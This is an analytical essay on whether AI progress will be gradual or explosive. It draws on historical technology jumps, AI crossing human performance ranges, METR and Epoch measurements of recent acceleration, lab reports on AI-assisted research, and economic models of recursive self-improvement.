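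The older treatment for syphilis, a course of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. But it was toxic and took about a year, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished. Penicillin took about eight days. This was an enormous improvement, but so was the arsenic drug introduced in 1910. It replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have worked. Progress had already been so fast that another great advance did not stand out from the trend. The researchers find it strange that deaths began to fall before penicillin arrived, and say they may have misunderstood part of the story.

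### Where jumps come from

Some jumps occur when a technology that has been improving steadily first becomes usable for a new purpose. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two British airmen flew across about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts puts this jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years. The Wright brothers' first machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of a liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Once aeroplanes could fly 1,600 miles, all the improvement in their speed affected the Atlantic record at once.

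People can sometimes foresee a jump like this. Grace notes that rockets had been gaining speed faster than planes, and that an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would far exceed the speed record. AI could make similar jumps. A system might become faster and cheaper for years while remaining too unreliable to work alone, then take over a job soon after it became reliable enough.

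Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of a product. Sixteen such trends, including the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. An engineer can push one feature very far by sacrificing others. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. This pattern supports Christiano's view that the abilities companies work hardest to improve will grow steadily.

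The Great Eastern also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend based on British warships. But those warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

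A jump can also mark the beginning of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

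### How long AI took to pass through the human range

Even without a jump, AI could go from weak to the best human performance very quickly if the two levels are close together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that they are, because the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein may be tiny compared with the range of possible minds. AI Impacts dated when AI matched a beginner at particular tasks and when it matched or passed the best humans. The table combines those dates with expert milestones and two more recent cases.

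| Task | Beginner or ordinary entrant | Expert | Best human or better | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1983 | 1997–2006 | 40–49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1990 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2015 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | not established | about 20 years to expert |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | not established | 3 years to expert |
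| Competition mathematics | 2022 | 2024 | not established | about 2 years to expert |
| Competition programming | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | under 4 years |

Chess has the best data because its rating system measures players' strength numerically. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) follows the best program from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when it passed the best human rating. At that average gain of 43 points a year, each year's best program would score about 56% against the previous year's.

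The 1997 date comes from IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. One match did not prove that Deep Blue was stronger overall, and ratings for humans and computers come from largely separate sets of games, so the exact date when computers passed the best humans is uncertain. But the pace of improvement did not change dramatically around human level. From 2006 to 2020, the best program gained 47 rating points a year. The human record rose by only 31 points in total after 2006, even though players could learn from the machines.

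Other dates in the table are less exact. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before illness forced him to withdraw, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). This suggests the two were roughly equal. In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy video game, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, cautions that how AlphaStar ranks against human players depends on how quickly it is allowed to issue commands.

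DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that beat him. Grace (2020) infers from these results, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, that the newer version should have been about Ke Jie's equal even if the older one would have beaten him only 11% of the time.

The three years for image recognition are the least comparable with the rest. The test allows five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports scores between 74% and 89% for five people, who were the researchers and a few friends. The expert level is the 94.9% scored by the better of two people who had studied the categories. Nobody competes seriously at this task, so we don't know how well a talented and dedicated person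 could do.

Mathematics has a better human comparison. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a test of competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva outscored the student in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 outscored the medallist in 2024. Systems from both companies reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, though some contestants still scored higher. By 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had left open for decades.

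In programming contests, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median human entrant in early 2022. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals for university teams, one more than the best human team. Contest problems are short and have clear answers, so this result did not show that AI had surpassed professional programmers at their whole job.

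### Why some crossings took decades and others months

How long AI takes to pass through the human range depends on how wide that range is and how fast AI improves, which depends partly on computing power. For most of the history of computer chess, the computing power available at a given price doubled about every two years, so a tenfold increase took nearly seven. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If going from beginner to champion required a thousand times as much computing power, it would take 20 years at the first rate and five at the second.

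Better methods can shorten this further. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer sold in 1994, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. If someone had discovered Stockfish's methods all at once in 1994, computer chess could have made a large jump without new hardware.

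How long AI takes to improve also depends on whether its skills are programmed by hand or learned. Go programs took decades to reach professional level, but AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017, 19 months after first beating a professional. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from random play and passed the best existing program in about four hours, using thousands of specialised chips. Researchers had taken some 60 years to develop the methods and hardware it used.

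Language models may also cross the human range quickly because developers can improve many skills at once and invest far more than anyone would in a program that only plays draughts. The chess record is good evidence that the human range can be wide, but it is therefore a poor guide to how many years AI will now take to cross such a range.

### When years are the wrong unit

AI Impacts' study of jumps included only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found progress so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stood out. In image recognition, a program called AlexNet started the modern boom in neural networks in 2012.

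The best error rate in the annual image-recognition contest was 28.2% in 2010, about 26% in 2011 and 15.3% with AlexNet. Simple extrapolation puts AlexNet only three or four years ahead of the trend, but *performance trends in ai* (2017) describes it as a discontinuity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because three years of progress can be a great deal in AI, even though it would hardly be noticeable in a field like bridge-building. The earlier trend also covered only two years, which is too short a period to show much about what was normal.

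The same problem affects jumps caused by spending. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing budgets were rising so steeply that such a project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend, so it would not have counted as a large jump, even though its rivals would surely have considered it one.

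### Technologies that improve themselves

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are rare, but it treats the question as open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers an explanation for their rarity. When thousands of researchers try to improve one thing, they divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, the unsolved ones limit the effect of any breakthrough, whereas if the solutions are alternatives, successes and disappointments tend to average out.

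This argument concerns how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research, not how fast the amount of research can grow. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, capability could rise sharply within a few months even if each unit of effort brought only the usual gain. The DeepMind paper explicitly allows for this possibility.

AI Impacts' historical cases contain almost no evidence about AI improving itself, because technologies such as pyramids don't help design their successors. Some technologies do contribute to their own improvement. Machine tools make better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design chips. These feedback loops have supported long periods of steady growth without an explosion, but people still did much of the work. The base rate of technological jumps is therefore good evidence against one human insight transforming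 AI overnight, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI research no longer needed people.

People often bring nuclear weapons into this argument. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the analogy concerns the chain reaction inside a nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The seven-thousand-year jump in explosive power is therefore not the relevant comparison, and counting how often new weapons beat old ones can't settle whether AI research has a similar threshold.

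The world economy is a closer precedent for growth that feeds itself. For most of history, better farming supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. In 2000, Hanson described economic history as a series of exponential periods. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another acceleration of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In a 2020 analysis for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman instead fitted one hyperbolic model to output estimates going back to 10,000 BC, and its median projection reached infinity in 2047.

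Hanson's account implies less warning than Roodman's, because the growth rate changes abruptly in Hanson's and rises throughout in Roodman's. The data may not be good enough to choose between them, because estimates of ancient output rely on guesses about population and income. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such figures provide little support for a single, steadily accelerating curve.

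Growth since about 1960 hasn't followed the hyperbola either. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has recently grown by about 3%, but the curve required growth to keep speeding up. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a similar curve for world population, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

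A common explanation for the slowdown since 1960 is that richer families had fewer children, so additional wealth no longer produced as many additional inventors. AI could restore that connection, because a company can use its income to buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher. The slowdown would then be a poor guide to the future. But the AI would have to replace human researchers, not just assist them, because the number of people available to work with it would still grow slowly.

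## Has AI progress sped up, and has it jumped?

The history of other technologies gives only a rough idea of what to expect from AI. Since 2025, several groups have measured AI's recent progress directly, and most found that it sped up. They disagree about how much and whether the speedup extends beyond programming and mathematics.

### Seven months, then four

In its original paper of March 2025, METR found that the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August the pace seemed to be rising. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems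 and training strengthens whatever led to good results. METR estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of only 2 hours and 18 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no "very large jumps".

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and retested 14 of the models. The table below gives the doubling time in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

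| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using the old estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as it would be if progress had accelerated. But the choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. These changes steepened the trend since 2023 without any new model appearing. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, though it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

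The tests were also becoming too easy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were still too hard for it. METR therefore could not tell whether Opus 4.6 was slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

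METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. It found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The rise from 12 hours in early 2026 to 27 in November can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because METR changed the tasks in between. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days the January table gave for the period since 2024, so it doesn't continue the shortening in that table.

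The new tasks also covered work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check an answer within seconds. It is harder to use for training models to choose a research direction, since people may not know for months whether the choice was good. Models are still weaker on hard-to-score tasks, but METR found that they were improving on those too.

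### Is the acceleration in the models or in the tasks?

An AI time horizon measured in hours can grow faster for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time people take. The analysis found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI therefore needs to improve only a little to go from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones, but much more to go from half-hour tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases in task length.

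GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may reflect this easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain 2025, when the best horizon rose from about one hour to about five. If anything, each doubling in that range should have been harder than the ones just before it.

ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, identified one possible bias that METR's public data can't rule out. METR may have given the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, in which case those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR estimated. Since only recent models can do these tasks, METR would be underestimating recent horizons and therefore the growth rate. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR left out, raises the horizons by 28–47% but has less effect on their growth rate.

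Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record. They used each curve to predict the next six months, compared the predictions with what happened, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than checking which curve best fits the existing points, because a flexible curve can nearly always fit them closely.

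For three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary language models and another for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and first appeared in 2024. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Grace found the same combination of a jump and a faster trend in most of the historical technologies whose growth rate changed sharply.

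Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the trend, because several accelerating curves also predicted each measure well. The cause of the change is also unclear. Around the same time, companies began using more computation for each answer, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason in writing.

The exception was WeirdML, whose results best fitted a single straight line. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on these conditions in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did speed up draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where companies have invested heavily and computers can check the answers, so they may exaggerate progress elsewhere. Forecasters can use these trends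 fairly directly to predict when AI will surpass mathematicians, but not when it will surpass managers or philosophers.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The main evidence for a further speed-up since late 2025 comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

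METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes its central published figure from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

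When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the central estimate, that would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Linch (2026) notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't supply more chips, so doubling overall progress this way would require researchers' work to go much more than twice as fast.

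Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on withheld material. It also wrote that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether the acceleration can continue.

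Whether progress is slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when the company observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

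METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

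### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic's scores might reflect a single jump rather than steadily faster growth. In 2026 the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, from a new family of models larger than its Opus models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

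In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. This pattern is hard to distinguish from faster growth without a jump. In rough numbers, METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. A jump of 4 points followed by growth of 25 points a year produces the same gain over the first year as steady growth of 29.

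In that example, the jump equals about three months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years of progress, or 150 points here. If Anthropic's index uses the same units as Epoch AI's, 150 points is more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Mythos could have surprised Anthropic's competitors and users without coming close to that threshold. Capability also has no natural unit, which makes it hard to call any model a big leap, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*.

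The simplest explanation for a jump at Mythos is that Anthropic used more computation. Larger models take more computation to train, so a company that moves to a much larger model in one release gets a gain all at once that it could have spread over several releases. This would require no new insight, and rivals with enough money could do the same. The jump would also be a poor guide to future progress, because Anthropic would have to increase its spending by a similar factor to repeat it.

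Using more computation for one model wouldn't by itself explain faster growth afterwards. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's researchers were also working faster because they used Mythos. If so, the jump would have contributed to the later acceleration. But the published chart has few points after Mythos, and Anthropic has not said publicly which models some of them represent.

### A steady index at Google

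Google DeepMind found no comparable change. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research among its main findings. AI had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The Gemini 4 Argon model itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater company investment.

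AI could have helped even if the index rose at a steady rate. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need AI's help just to maintain its old pace. The above-trend score of the company's newest model could be the start of an acceleration, a single jump or ordinary variation, and one data point isn't enough to tell which.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to give AI more credit. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed, or he may have meant that AI contributed a lot to progress that wasn't unusually fast. He gave no measurements, so his remark is weaker evidence about the pace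 than the October report, but it makes that report harder to use as proof that AI contributes little.

Google's steady index and Anthropic's doubled pace could both be correct. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers lies between them, as we would expect if one leading company had sped up sharply and others much less. But the companies calculate their indexes separately, and Anthropic has withheld much of its data, so outsiders can't compare them properly.

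### What the agents do all day

OpenAI has published more than the others about how its own researchers use AI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably rise less than these measures because many other things could hold research back.

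OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detailed results in November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing on coding agents in a day.

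The two reports don't contradict each other, because a system can complete some tasks that take days while failing at more than half of those that take a few hours. But "can do tasks of a few days" sounds much more impressive without a success rate. The spending figure shows how much the company values the agents' help, or hopes to, but it is weak evidence of how much faster its models improve.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used such figures to attack the standard charts. He estimated models' METR time horizons at 80% success from their scores on the Epoch index, then compared these estimates with success rates on real work inside the companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110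 times as long as either. Naam also estimated that the best AI available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which by his calculation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of this gap arises because METR's November measurement of 27 hours was for 50% success. The horizon at 80% is usually much shorter, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter as long. At the same ratio, 27 hours would become about seven, and the gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would be about 34-fold rather than 133-fold, close to the figure in Naam's comparison of the same models.

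The required success rate matters too. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is much larger at an 80% success rate because the agents also failed at many short tasks. On METR's curve, with the steepness measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI that succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks should succeed at only about 21% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did more than twice as well. In real research, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length, as the contrast between checking training runs and writing inference code also suggests.

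In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the best basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each company's own models with estimates for the same models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers give to agents can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% overall, the agents must then complete 94% of the possible tasks. On a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, this alone would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon of any length. METR mostly uses tasks that people have already completed, so a fair comparison would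 need to show how often human researchers succeed at the tasks given to agents.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts predicted. But four months is a very short record, about the time METR would expect one doubling to take. The tasks may also have become harder. OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which could hide an improvement even in tasks of the same length.

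Naam is nevertheless right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unaided in a real laboratory. How much this delays the date when AI surpasses human researchers depends on how fast real-world horizons grow. If they also double every 3.6 months, closing a 33-fold gap takes about 18 months, but it could take many years if they grow much more slowly, as Naam believes.

### Exponential, or faster still?

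In software and mathematics, the evidence best supports roughly exponential growth until 2024, a modest jump when reasoning models arrived that year, and faster exponential growth since. A single exponential with a seven-month doubling time no longer fits the record. The Anthropic data suggest that progress has sped up again since October 2025, at least at one company. None of these measurements shows anything like decades of progress in one jump. There is much less evidence about work that depends on judgement.

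It is harder to tell whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, which would make growth superexponential. In an invented example, two AI trends both start with a time horizon of one hour. The first doubles every four months. The second takes 4.9 months for its first doubling, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from the start | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
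|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time (hours) | 1 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 13 | 32 | 181 | 1,024 |
| Shrinking doubling time (hours) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11 | 32 | 509 | about 70,000 |

For the first 20 months, roughly the time between METR's first paper and its November 2026 update, the two trends never differ by more than about 26%. The uncertainty in a single measurement is much larger. Even after the January revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Yet by month 40, AI on the first trend can do tasks that take a person half a working year, while AI on the second can do tasks that would take a person 35 years. On the second trend, task length would reach infinity in month 49.

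More measurements would reduce the random error, but errors that affect long tasks differently from short ones could still bend the curve in either direction. Epoch AI's method of testing predictions helps because the two trends diverge widely after month 20. By month 30 they differ by a factor of 2.8, which should be detectable if METR can still measure horizons that long. Those measurements would be very expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 500 hours would require 50,000 hours of skilled work, or about 25 working years.

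## Can AI's contribution to AI research turn gradual growth into an explosion?

We can't yet tell from measurements whether AI's doubling time will keep shrinking, so the case for an explosion rests largely on an argument about what would cause one. I. J. Good made that argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

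Good's argument makes repeated improvement plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the improvements would be. If the first new machine were 10% better than its designer, the second 5% better than the first, and each later gain half the one before, the process could continue forever without producing a machine 25% better than the original designer.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the missing part as an equation:

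Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is superexponential. The equation is hard to test because neither intelligence nor recalcitrance has a natural unit.

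### The yield on research

Recent models avoid this problem by tracking software efficiency, which is how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of hardware. If AI does all AI research and the hardware never changes, doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of automated researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling.

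The yield r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| Yield | Months for each successive doubling | Gain in the first 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, ... | 64-fold |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, ... | 8-fold |
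| r = 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192, ... | 4-fold |

When r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers do the work, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. However many doublings there are, they take less than 41 months in total, so growth is hyperbolic. When r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so twice as many researchers take twice as long to do it. In general, if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

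The mathematics comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L equals CA, where C is the fixed stock of hardware. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth is superexponential when λ is greater than β. The yield r is λ/β, and the table assumes that λ is 1.

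This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Is the yield above 1?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. They therefore thought the first AI systems able to do all AI research might create dramatically better ones within months, even without more hardware.

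Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, but nearly all their ranges include values below 1.

How far r exceeds 1 also matters. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take 40 months when r is 2, 75 months when r is 1.2, and 120 months when r is exactly 1. An r of 1.2 would produce an explosion by definition, but for several years it would look much like ordinary exponential growth.

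The starting speed may matter more. If replacing human researchers with AI cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, every figure in the table would be divided by 12. Even with r at 0.5, which is too low for a self-sustaining explosion, the first four doublings would then take 15 months instead of the four years they would take at the old steady pace. Davidson and Houlden guessed that a software explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

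### The time around the loop

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if capability has no upper limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year. Even if those four improve capability twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the total gain is enormous but finite. If the generation times instead keep halving, from 1 year to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without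 limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, designing and building a new generation of chips takes some minimum time.

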